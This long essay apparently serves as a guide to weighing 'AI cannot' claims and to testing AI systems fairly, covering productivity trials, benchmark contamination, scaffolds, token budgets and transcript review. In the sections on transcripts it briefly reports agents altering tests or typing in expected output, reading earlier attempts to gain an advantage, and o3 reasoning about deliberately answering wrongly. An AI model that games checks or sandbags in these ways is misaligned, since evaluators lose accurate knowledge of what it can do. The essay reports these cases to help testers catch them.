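According to Axios, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose objected that the study covered only three models. By then OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. The objection is fair if someone uses the study's percentages to describe today's chatbots. It has less force against the finding about communication, because a model with more medical knowledge still depends on what the patient tells it.

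That finding can go out of date too. People change slowly, but developers can train a model to ask about the symptom that the user left out, and a newer model may already do so. A higher score on medical exam questions wouldn't show this, since the models in the study already did well when given complete descriptions. Tests with simulated patients wouldn't show it either. The Oxford researchers tried them, and Reiter concludes from the study that they can't replace experiments with people. Reiter also warns against assuming that GPT-5.4, the latest OpenAI model at the time of the post, would do much better. It might, but only a comparable experiment can show whether it does.

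### The developers whom AI slowed down

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source programmers working on their own projects. The programmers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers believed that AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*).

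METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

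The bigger problem was that some programmers and tasks were missing from the study. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours and that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some participants also ran agents in the background while they worked on something else, which made their hours hard to count.

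Most of these gaps lower the estimated speed-up, since the missing people and tasks are those for which AI probably saves the most time. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was larger than the raw figures, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Some people still reported the 18% as a new finding, and Bowley wrote the post to correct them.

Attempts at a better estimate depend heavily on their assumptions. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) re-analyses the data and estimates a speed-up of about 20%, compared with about 6% for the whole sample, but it uses values chosen to favour a large effect. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa infers that coding agents alone more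 than doubled researchers' output. This inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

The 19% slowdown remains a sound result about early-2025 tools used by people who knew their projects well. It is out of date as a statement about AI and programmers in general, and METR no longer treats it as one. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that more recent models appear to cause "material acceleration". The original result still circulates partly because it is precise and there is no trustworthy number to replace it. As the tools improved, it became harder to find programmers who would work without them for comparison.

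### Do shared failures last?

Reiter argues more broadly that a score for one model is soon worthless, but a failure shared by every model tested "may indicate a fundamental limitation". The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan similarly think that many failures are structural and will outlast any particular model. Checking whether models share a failure is a sensible way to decide which old findings to take seriously, because a quirk of one company's training is unlikely to explain why three developers' models fail in the same way.

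But models released at about the same time tend to have similar training data and methods, so a failure they share may be limited to that generation. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) altered 149 familiar puzzles so that the well-known answer was wrong. Every model tested missed at least 40% of them, which by Reiter's test suggests a general limitation. Yet the failure was shrinking fast, since GPT-4o solved 30% of the puzzles and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 solved 60%.

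*BrainBench* (2026), a set of trick questions, shows the same pattern with an exception. On questions that hide a physical constraint, GPT-4o mini scored 0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73%. On questions about negation and exceptions, GPT-4o mini had the best score (73%) and the much newer GPT-5.4, with reasoning on, had the worst (47%). Each percentage seems to come from only about 15 answers, so that reversal could be luck, but it is still a reason to check the particular failure rather than assume a newer model has fixed it.

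Inventing facts is more plausibly a structural failure than falling for trick questions, because more reasoning doesn't reliably prevent it. In *HalluWorld* (2026), reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.6's errors about what was in front of it from 3.7% to 1.7%, but raised its errors about what would happen next from 20.1% to 25.2%. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models with questions about things that do not exist. Reasoning models made up more than other models did, though they were better at declining when the question was simply whether the thing existed. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 citing the wrong code change for a feature of the Python language in an answer that looked plausible.

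These results fit "reduced but persistent" better than "structural". *HalluWorld* and *PhantomBench* compare models that reason with models that don't, so they can't show whether the problem is shrinking from one generation to the next. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro got obscure facts wrong mainly because it failed to recall them, which undermines the popular explanation that models have no room to store them. It had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages in the sample and 99.5% from the most-visited. Without reasoning, it could retrieve 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning helped more with the obscure facts. Wikipedia is a favourable source, though, and models may not have stored facts that appear only in a local archive.

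Tasks with many parts that all have to be right also seem to be a lasting difficulty. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of computer use in which several agents can get in one another's way, Claude Opus 5 had the best pass rate, 25.2%, although its mean score was 64.2%. Models evidently get much of a task right and then fail on the rest, as they did with the longer puzzles. But the level at which this difficulty stops a system can change between versions. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 3.0% of these tasks, and its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash, passed 18.5%.

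People who distrust structural claims can point to many changes of this sort, including the rapid rise in scores on the freelance projects. Their record is good, but it doesn't justify assuming that any given failure has gone. The record is also skewed by selection, since a failure that disappears makes a better story than one that remains. The reasonable course is to test a new model on shared failures first. A structural argument deserves more weight if it includes a mechanism and what would remove it, as the work on the reversal curse does, because readers can then check whether developers have removed it. Even a correct structural argument applies to the model, and the system around the model may still avoid the failure, for example by writing a program or looking the fact up.

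### Questions to ask of any "AI cannot" claim

- Which model failed, on what date, and with which tools and settings?
- Was the task possible under the rules of the test? Six pairs of actors and agents with a boat for three were not.
- What was the first mistake? An illegal move at step 40 and an answer that stops at the length limit both score zero, but they have different causes.
- Does the same model succeed if the tester changes the format or allows a tool, and would that count as success for the purpose at hand?
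- Did the model fail alone, or did people fail while using it? A newer model's exam score doesn't settle the second case.
- Did every model fail, and were older models failing more often? A shared failure that is shrinking gives little reason to expect a permanent limit.
- If the claim is that the limit is structural, what is the mechanism, and do current systems still have it?
- Has anyone repeated the test on a current system? If so, which people, tasks or attempts are missing from the repeat, and in which direction would they move the result?

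## Choosing tasks at the edge of what systems can do

Often nobody has tested AI on the task a reader cares about, and the only way to find out if AI can do it is to try. In a July 2024 post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, *Gradually, then Suddenly*, Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consultants' experiment, suggested keeping an "impossibility list". He advised people and organisations to list tasks that AI has failed in their own experiments but can almost do, and to try them again on each new model. His example was writing a satisfying mystery for a reader to solve, which no model could do at the time.

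Mollick describes these as things AI can "definitely not do today". Failed attempts can't prove that AI is unable to do a task, so each entry should include the model and the date.

The list is useful because a small improvement in a model can greatly change what people do with it. Digital cameras sold poorly until their resolution roughly matched a Polaroid's, then took over the market within a couple of years. Mollick had just seen something similar with AI when he wanted a graph made from sales figures in an old PDF. GPT-4 had got this kind of job badly wrong, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it almost flawlessly, and he decided to use AI for such work from then on.

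Near-misses also reveal more about a new model than easy or hopeless tasks do. Suppose a new model triples the odds of success on every task. If the old model completed a task 30% of the time, the new one will complete it 56% of the time, and about 50 attempts with each model would usually be enough to detect the change. A success rate of 1% would rise only to 3%, and a rate of 97% only to 99%. Detecting either change would take roughly 800 attempts with each model.

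Mollick wants firms to do this more formally. In a December 2024 post quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, Mollick asked whether firms had assigned anyone to run that week's new models through internal, validated tests, and whether the results had changed any plans. He wanted non-technical staff to take part in the testing.

In *Giving your AI a Job Interview* (One Useful Thing, November 2025), Mollick adds that the few robust public benchmarks cover mathematics, science, reasoning and coding, which may not be what a firm needs. He asked several models to rate a dubious plan for delivering guacamole by drone, ten times each. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but some models were enthusiastic and others sceptical. A firm that takes business advice from AI would want to know whether its model tends towards enthusiasm or scepticism, and would have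 to check again several times a year as new models came out.

### Informal probes

The simplest test is to give every model the same odd request. Since October 2024, Willison has asked new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, an image format that consists of written instructions. Pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw, and pelicans can't ride bicycles. Each drawing costs a few cents, and anyone can compare two years of results at a glance. The drawings give a rough idea of how well a model fits parts together. They don't measure anything most users need, so their wider value depends on whether models that draw better pelicans are also more useful.

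A firm learns much more about its own needs by replaying finished work. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* recommends collecting 20 to 50 real tasks from recent work, each with the outcome that people accepted. But the accepted outcome may not be the only good one, or even correct. The files can also reveal the answer, for example in an email sent after the decision. And the sample includes only work that people managed to finish.

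A third approach is to take a task that AI has solved and make it harder until the AI fails. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, by Hume, describes doing this to a hiring test at Anthropic in which applicants make a program run faster on a simulated chip. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 beat almost all human applicants within the four-hour limit. Hume used the model to find the point where it began to struggle, made that the new starting point, and cut the limit to two hours.

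The new version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour. Hume then built a test from one of the trickiest problems in his own work, and the model solved that too when given longer to think. He suspects its training data included plenty of material on that problem, since engineers on many platforms have struggled with it. The model finally failed on a set of strange puzzles in a tiny programming language, where ordinary experience is little help.

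Hardening a task this way locates one model's capability boundary quite precisely, but the task can become less like real work as it gets harder. By Hume's account, Anthropic's engineers still had plenty to do, such as difficult debugging and designing whole systems, but he couldn't test those objectively in two hours. Opus 4.5 failed at the puzzles he used instead, but they don't necessarily represent the work the firm still needed people for.

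Testers can also ask specialists where systems break. In early 2026 a group of mathematicians started First Proof by posting ten research-level problems with the answers encrypted. The Harvard Mathematics Department recounts that AI models collectively solved at least six within a week. Some of the proposed solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes unclear how much mathematicians had guided the AI. The organisers added controls for a second batch. The best model got six or seven of those ten problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. This is a stronger result than the first, despite the similar score, because one model achieved it alone rather than several models collectively.

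Humanity's Last Exam is a much larger collection of specialists' questions. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it with a consortium of contributors because models were scoring above 90% on popular older benchmarks, as they explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Specialists can write questions that an outsider could not, but they naturally think of what is hard for people, so an expert exam may miss models' weaknesses in work that people find ordinary.

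### How a popular test loses its value

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It usually raises scores, so it is a reason to doubt a model's successes but rarely its failures. Many benchmarks have public answer keys, and developers may train on them by accident or to get a better score.

Readers often ask Willison whether companies train models to draw his pelican. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), he replied that he would catch them by trying other animals on other vehicles and seeing whether the drawings were much worse. In April 2026, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 small enough to run on his laptop drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7, which got the bicycle frame wrong. So he tried one of his secret backup tests, a flamingo on a unicycle, and again preferred Qwen's drawing, as he describes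 in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican...* (2026). This result makes it less likely that the model had memorised a pelican, but the flamingo test is no longer secret, and developers can now train on it too.

Dylan Castillo ran a larger check in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (2026). He paired eight animals with six vehicles and had seven models draw each of the 48 combinations three times. Another AI model scored the 1,008 images from 1 to 5. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48. After adjusting for the difficulty of each combination, Castillo found that no company's models did significantly better on the famous pelican on a bicycle than on the other combinations.

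The experiment makes large-scale cheating on this one drawing unlikely, but it would miss a boost smaller than about 0.6 points. The adjusted comparison would also miss a boost that all seven companies shared, because it measures each company against the average. Castillo points out that he couldn't detect whether a company had trained its model on SVG drawing in general.

At least one company seems to have done that. In February 2026 Google's Jeff Dean posted an animation of a pelican on a bicycle, along with a frog on a penny-farthing and a giraffe driving a tiny car. In an October entry on his *pelican-riding-a-bicycle* page (2026), Willison calls the drawings by Google's Gemini 4 Argon "all excellent" and notes that Google's staff are known to have invested in SVG. The model really can draw, so this isn't contamination, but a good pelican is now weaker evidence of its other abilities.

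In November Willison found that pelicans drawn by Meta's Muse Ember were comparable to those drawn by Muse Wonder, which costs 40 times as much. Playcode's *MacBook SVG Benchmark* (2026) now uses the pelican only as a control that every model passes. It ranks 40 models by how well they draw a MacBook, because people know what one looks like and notice small errors.

Fresh variants of a task can reveal memorised answers, as the altered puzzles in *PHANTOM RECALL* did, but not training on the general skill, because that training improves performance on the variants too. Anyone who uses drawings to choose a model for office work would still have to test models on that work.

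### Building a private set

Real work is the better source of tasks for someone deciding which jobs to give to AI. Invented puzzles are better for finding out why a model fails, because the tester can change one thing at a time, and a new puzzle is less likely to be in the training data.

If the tasks are public, other people can check them and compare results, but the tasks stop being useful sooner. First Proof's organisers got some of the advantages of both public and private tasks by publishing the problems first and the answers later. A private set stays private only if the AI provider doesn't train on what its customers type, so the tester should check the terms of the account. Answers can also leak between attempts. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the saved history of earlier attempts, so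 each attempt should start from a clean copy.

A set of tasks can cover many jobs thinly or one job in detail. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-building benchmarks*, took the broad approach, starting with 2,058 core tasks in business, management and computing occupations from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked out the 149 (7%) that a practical exam could test using only text and no tools. The model then wrote the exams, with materials, an answer key and a scoring program.

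The leading models had median scores of 65–79% and did worst on manipulating data and financial calculations. The exams were cheap to produce and are easy to update. But one of the main safeguards was to check that the scoring program gave the answer key full marks. This shows only that the two agree, and both could be wrong if the model misunderstood the job.

Covering many jobs in depth takes a lot of expert time. For GDPval, OpenAI had experts with an average of 14 years' experience write projects that took people four to seven hours, and other experts spent more than an hour grading each one. Most firms can do this for one job, though few can do it for every job. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a great start, because early changes to an AI product tend to have effects large enough to show up in a small sample.

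The tasks should also differ in difficulty. Anthropic separates hard tasks, which show what a new model has gained, from tasks a model should pass nearly every time, which show whether a change has broken something. The software company Notion does something similar, according to Summify's summary of Latent Space's *Notion’s Token Town*, an interview with Notion's cofounder and head of AI. Notion requires a high pass rate on some tests before it launches a product, and keeps others at a pass rate of about 30% to see where models need to improve.

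The tester should decide what counts as success before seeing any output, because polished work can make a lenient standard seem reasonable. Anthropic's rule is that two experts, judging independently, should agree on whether an answer passes. The tester also needs a reference solution that meets every criterion, to prove that the task is possible. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model fails all of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken.

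A bad criterion can greatly distort a score. On CORE-Bench, a public benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% at first, partly because the grader expected "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". After Anthropic's staff fixed the errors and used a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. A criterion can also allow too few methods. In another test, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that got the customer a better result, but the grader recorded a failure. It is usually better to judge the result than the steps, as long as the criterion also lists anything the system must not do.

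### A ten-task set for a bookkeeper

For example, a firm with 20 employees that has closed last year's accounts already knows the right answer to most of its bookkeeper's tasks from that year.

| Task | Passes if | First guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sort 60 bank transactions into the firm's categories | At least 58 match the closed accounts | Pass |
| 2. Copy 25 scanned invoices into a spreadsheet | Every supplier, date and amount is right | Pass |
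| 3. Reconcile a bank statement with records that contain a duplicate payment | It finds the duplicate and the balances agree to the penny | Uncertain |
| 4. Reconcile a month that has no errors | It reports no errors and changes nothing | Uncertain |
| 5. Work out pay for a month in which one person left and another changed hours | All 20 payments match the correct ones | Uncertain |
| 6. Write to a customer who is late paying and disputes one item | It asks only for the undisputed amount and gives the right due date | Uncertain |
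| 7. Prepare a sales-tax return with three receipts missing | The other figures are right and it lists the three receipts without guessing their amounts | Uncertain |
| 8. Build a 12-month cash forecast | The totals match the reference and update correctly when someone changes the sales figure | Uncertain |
| 9. Close a month's accounts in a copy of the firm's software | The final balances match and no other month has changed | Fail |
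| 10. Explain why the stock records drifted from the warehouse count over 11 months | It finds both causes the accountant found, cites the entries and adds no false ones | Fail |

A second bookkeeper should do the tasks and grade a few sample answers against the criteria before any model attempts the tasks. If the two bookkeepers disagree about whether an answer passes, the criterion needs rewriting. Tasks 3 and 4 belong together because a system that reports a duplicate payment every month would pass task 3 without being useful.

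The last column is a guess, which the firm replaces with results from the first run. If a current system passes tasks 9 and 10 over several attempts, the firm can make them harder, for example by adding a third cause to the stock problem. It can also hold back a few months of accounts as fresh variants, in case someone adjusts the instructions to suit only these ten tasks.

The total is less informative than the individual results. A rise from five passes to six could easily be luck. But if the new pass is task 7, the tax return, and AI passes it again when the test is repeated, the firm could start giving AI that task, with someone checking the work. The set doesn't cover phone calls, or the bookkeeper's knowledge of which suppliers will wait for their money, so even ten passes wouldn't show that AI could do the whole job.

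### Three shortfalls on a 2025 list

Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* contains a 2025 list of ordinary work that people from AI companies, universities and other firms expected the AI of the time to struggle with. The list comes from their discussion, and they ran no tests.

**Managing complexity, such as writing code that fits a large existing program.** The list quotes the programmer David Crawshaw, who found in January 2025 that models were too easily distracted by irrelevant code. This shortfall has mostly gone. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bug reports from popular Python projects, Anthropic says scores rose from 40% to more than 80% in a year. The projects are public, so contamination may account for some of the rise, but the change was also visible in everyday use. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), Willison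 says coding agents went from often working to mostly working in November 2025. He had already written in January 2026 that a small improvement had opened up many much harder problems. The code-review company Qodo nearly missed the improvement, because its tests asked for code in a single step and the gains were in longer tasks.

**Judging when to carry on and when to stop.** Claude Opus 4.5 still stopped too early on Hume's hiring test because it was convinced that the chip's memory made further progress impossible. Most human applicants reach the same wrong conclusion. When Hume told it what score was achievable, it found the trick and matched the best human. Newer models may do better, and a firm can check by giving one a problem with a known better solution without mentioning that the solution exists.

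**Writing a blog post with real insight.** In November 2025 Mollick asked four models for a paragraph about someone with 47 words left to speak in their life. Gemini 2.5 Pro miscounted the words. GPT-5 counted correctly, but Mollick found its fiction prone to elaborate metaphors that sometimes made the story less coherent. In October 2026 OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Terra as having "clearer, more natural writing", but an advertisement isn't a test, and clear prose can still lack an original idea. Of the three shortfalls, this one's current state is the least certain. An editor could test it by mixing AI drafts with posts by people, removing the names and asking colleagues which ones taught them something.

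## Giving a system a fair test

A model's failure on the bookkeeper's tax return counts against it only if the tester supplied the right files, working tools and enough time. The set-up can matter as much as the model. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed ways of improving a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser or picking the best of several answers. They estimated how much more computing power the developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. For most of the techniques, the answer was more than five times as much, and for some it was more than twenty times. The estimates come from published results, and researchers seldom publish techniques that don't work, so an ordinary tester should probably expect smaller improvements.

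### Choosing the set-up

Many companies host open models, whose weights anyone can download, but some run them badly, so choosing the right model by name doesn't guarantee a fair test of it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes sending the same questions to several hosts. Some returned empty or cut-off answers. One host never received the setting for reasoning effort, so an OpenAI model scored the same at low, medium and high. The hosts had more trouble with a newer model than with established ones, and new models are the ones people most want to test. A tester can catch many of these problems by first trying to reproduce a score that the developer has published.

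More reasoning doesn't always help. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) compared a higher and a lower reasoning setting in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and accuracy at the higher setting was the same or worse in 21 of them. The models date from 2025, and "high" meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning for Anthropic's, so this is weak evidence about current models at their highest settings. It is still a good reason to try two settings on a few tasks first.

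On simple question sets, the exact wording of the prompt now matters little. Epoch AI tried several prompts and settings on 198 science questions and got average scores from 74% to 80%, about the same spread as when it repeated a single version. Contradictory instructions do more damage. AssistantBench, a test of web research, tells agents to return a blank if they can't find the answer, but Kapoor and colleagues used a scaffold that told them to return an answer and flag it. Some models then submitted an explanation of why they weren't answering, and the grader marked it wrong. The benchmark also tells agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes didn't answer even after finding the information it needed.

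A sensible standard is to give the model what a competent newcomer would get. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people METR times on its tasks generally get the same instructions and resources as the AI agents. In the bookkeeper's case, the model should have the firm's list of categories and an earlier tax return, since it has no other access to what the bookkeeper knows by heart.

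Testers can easily overlook the tools a system needs because they already have those tools themselves. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite work in which adding a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10%. The computer's memory can also change a score. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work done by typing commands, with six different limits on computing resources. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Extra resources mostly prevented crashes, up to about three times the recommended amount. Beyond that, they let the agent use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software libraries.

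### Changing only the scaffold

METR runs most of its tests in two general-purpose scaffolds. In the simpler one, ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, it proposes several actions, compares them and carries out the best. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding products did not clearly outperform these scaffolds, although some readers suspect that commercial products have a large advantage. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and ReAct, with Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of random resamplings of the data. GPT-5 in Codex beat GPT-5 in Triframe in only 14.5%. One possible reason is that companies design these products for a person who checks in during the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there.

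The same switch also made a large difference to the same model on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. According to the post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, moving from the benchmark's own scaffold to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it to 95%. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard shows that the run in Claude Code also cost less, at $87 instead of $169. But the older Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code, scoring 42% compared with 51% in the benchmark's scaffold. The benchmark's developers suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or that detailed instructions that helped weaker models hindered a stronger one.

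These results are compatible if METR's scaffolds were already adequate and the CORE-Bench scaffold was limiting Opus 4.5's performance. A bad scaffold can greatly lower a model's score, but switching from one good scaffold to another may raise it very little.

Starace (2026, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*) ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Each model had three attempts at each question. On the harder questions, the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst scaffolds was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for GPT-5.5. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, had the largest gap on these questions.

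The 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a software fault. Counting those attempts as failures reduces it to 14 points. The ReAct scaffold, in which Opus did worst, also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may explain some of the gap. Luck also adds something to every gap of this kind, because the difference between the best and worst of three scores can never be negative.

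Scaffolds can also differ more in token use than in accuracy. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds. Pass rates were within 8 points of each other, but tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. Under a tight token limit, a less efficient scaffold would run out of tokens on tasks that the model could otherwise finish.

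### Time and token budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the token budget alone in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Most of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models in the same scaffold and allowed far more tokens than testers usually do.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
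|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because the usual token budgets are already large. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench started with a tiny budget, yet scores still barely improved. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. The FrontierMath figure is the least reliable because it is based on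 only 12 problems and varied greatly between models.

A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. On AISI's hacking exercises, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated time horizon at 80% success from about 2 hours to 14. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

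METR checks whether a token budget is large enough by recalculating the score from existing runs as if each had stopped at a smaller number of tokens, counting unfinished runs as failures. It repeats this for larger and larger numbers. If the score is still rising at the limit, the model may be able to do more with a larger budget. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, and the preliminary result was almost the same. A cap on the number of steps can also make the score level off, so levelling off doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit.

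The right budget also depends on the purpose. If a firm will pay no more than $5 for a bank reconciliation, it should test the system with a $5 budget. A failure then shows that the system can't do the job at that price, which may be all the firm needs to know.

### Reading transcripts

A transcript, the full record of what a model wrote and did during a task, often shows why an attempt failed. Before the main test, METR reads transcripts from a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. The main test uses different tasks, because adjusting a scaffold to the test tasks would inflate the score.

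| What the transcript shows | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A browser crashes, or a file is missing | Broken environment | Repair it and run the task again |
| The model declines, or a filter blocks the request | Refusal | Report it separately, and seek access without the filter if the purpose justifies it |
| Work stops in the middle of a step | Exhausted budget | Repeat with a larger budget |
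| An expert accepts the answer but the grader rejects it | Wrong answer key or overly strict scoring | Correct it and regrade every model |
| The right answer appears without the work needed to reach it | Leaked answer | Remove the leak and run the task again |
| The agent changes the tests or types in the expected output | Exploited scoring | Count a failure and close the loophole |
| Everything works and the model makes a mistake | Real failure | Record the first mistake |

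Finding a fault doesn't prove that it caused the failure. On three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had run into a crashed browser, missing file or similar obstacle in roughly 40% of failed tasks, but some of those agents would have failed anyway. In Anthropic's memory experiment, tripling the resources cut the rate of infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% without significantly raising the score, because most of the crashed attempts weren't heading for a correct solution. The tester therefore has to repeat an attempt that hit a fault, since neither a pass nor a failure can safely be assumed.

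Refusals can be common in tests of dangerous skills. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's filter in 30%. Neither result shows that the model lacked the skill.

Several agents also gave up early on difficult exercises, and about 30% of their messages suggested that the task was impossible with the information provided. Giving up is harder to classify. If telling the agent in the prompt to persist solves the problem, the model already had the ability, but users who don't know to add that instruction will still see it give up.

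A wrong answer key can show up as an unusual pattern of failures across models. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. In the airline part of τ-Bench, where an agent deals with a simulated customer, they found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In some, the official answer contradicted the policy the agent had to follow. On average, agents got 20.8% of all 50 tasks right five times out of five, compared with 40.0% of the sound tasks, which implies only 1.6% of the faulty ones. Because the search started from tasks that agents failed, it would more easily miss faulty tasks that agents wrongly passed.

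Scoring faults can be much more mundane. When METR tested the Claude Code and Codex scaffolds, its scoring program rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR found the fault by reading the attempts where the new scaffolds did far worse than the old ones.

False successes are a particular problem with agents. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, Hamin and Edelman warn that an agent that can run code has many unintended ways to complete a task. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on AssistantBench in which an agent had found the official answer online, and several on other benchmarks in which agents typed in plausible results to pass the tests. Testers can also leak answers themselves. One scaffold supplied with τ-Bench included real test questions among its worked examples, and Kapoor and colleagues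 noticed only after paying for the runs.

A model may also underperform on purpose. For example, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty for doing too well.

Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts, so testers use AI models to search them. METR also uses keyword searches, and several people then check whatever the searches flag. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that detected many cases of cheating. AISI recommends comparing a sample of the AI's labels with human labels before relying on the AI's. A firm with ten bookkeeping tasks can read every transcript. It should read the passes as carefully as the failures, because a review of failures alone can only raise the score.

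### How many attempts are enough

Once the set-up works, the tester still has to allow for luck. Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest success rate still compatible with *n* failures, at the usual 95% level, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

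This is a one-sided bound, meaning that it limits only how high the true rate could be.

| Failures in a row | True success rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

From about 30 failures onwards, dividing 3 by the number of failures gives nearly the same answer. Ruling out a success rate above 5% on a single project takes 59 failed attempts, which could cost almost $3,000 at the $50 limit that the Center for AI Safety set for most models on its freelance projects.

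The same formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, gives the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, which researchers call pass@k. With a 10% success rate and ten attempts, pass@k is 65%.

The formula works for one task at a time and can mislead when applied to a benchmark average. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on every task, it would solve 97% of them within five attempts, but with the split METR found, it would solve only about two-thirds.

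### When one success is enough

One success in many attempts shows that a system can do a task, and it can also be enough for everyday work if someone can easily tell which attempt succeeded. For example, a programmer can run ten versions of a program through a good set of tests and keep the one that passes. Generating ten versions of a legal opinion doesn't help if no one can tell which is right.

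McFadyen and colleagues measured how much this kind of checking helps. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit repeated answers added 25.2 points when the software reported whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Even the 9.3-point gain overstates the benefit in ordinary use, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

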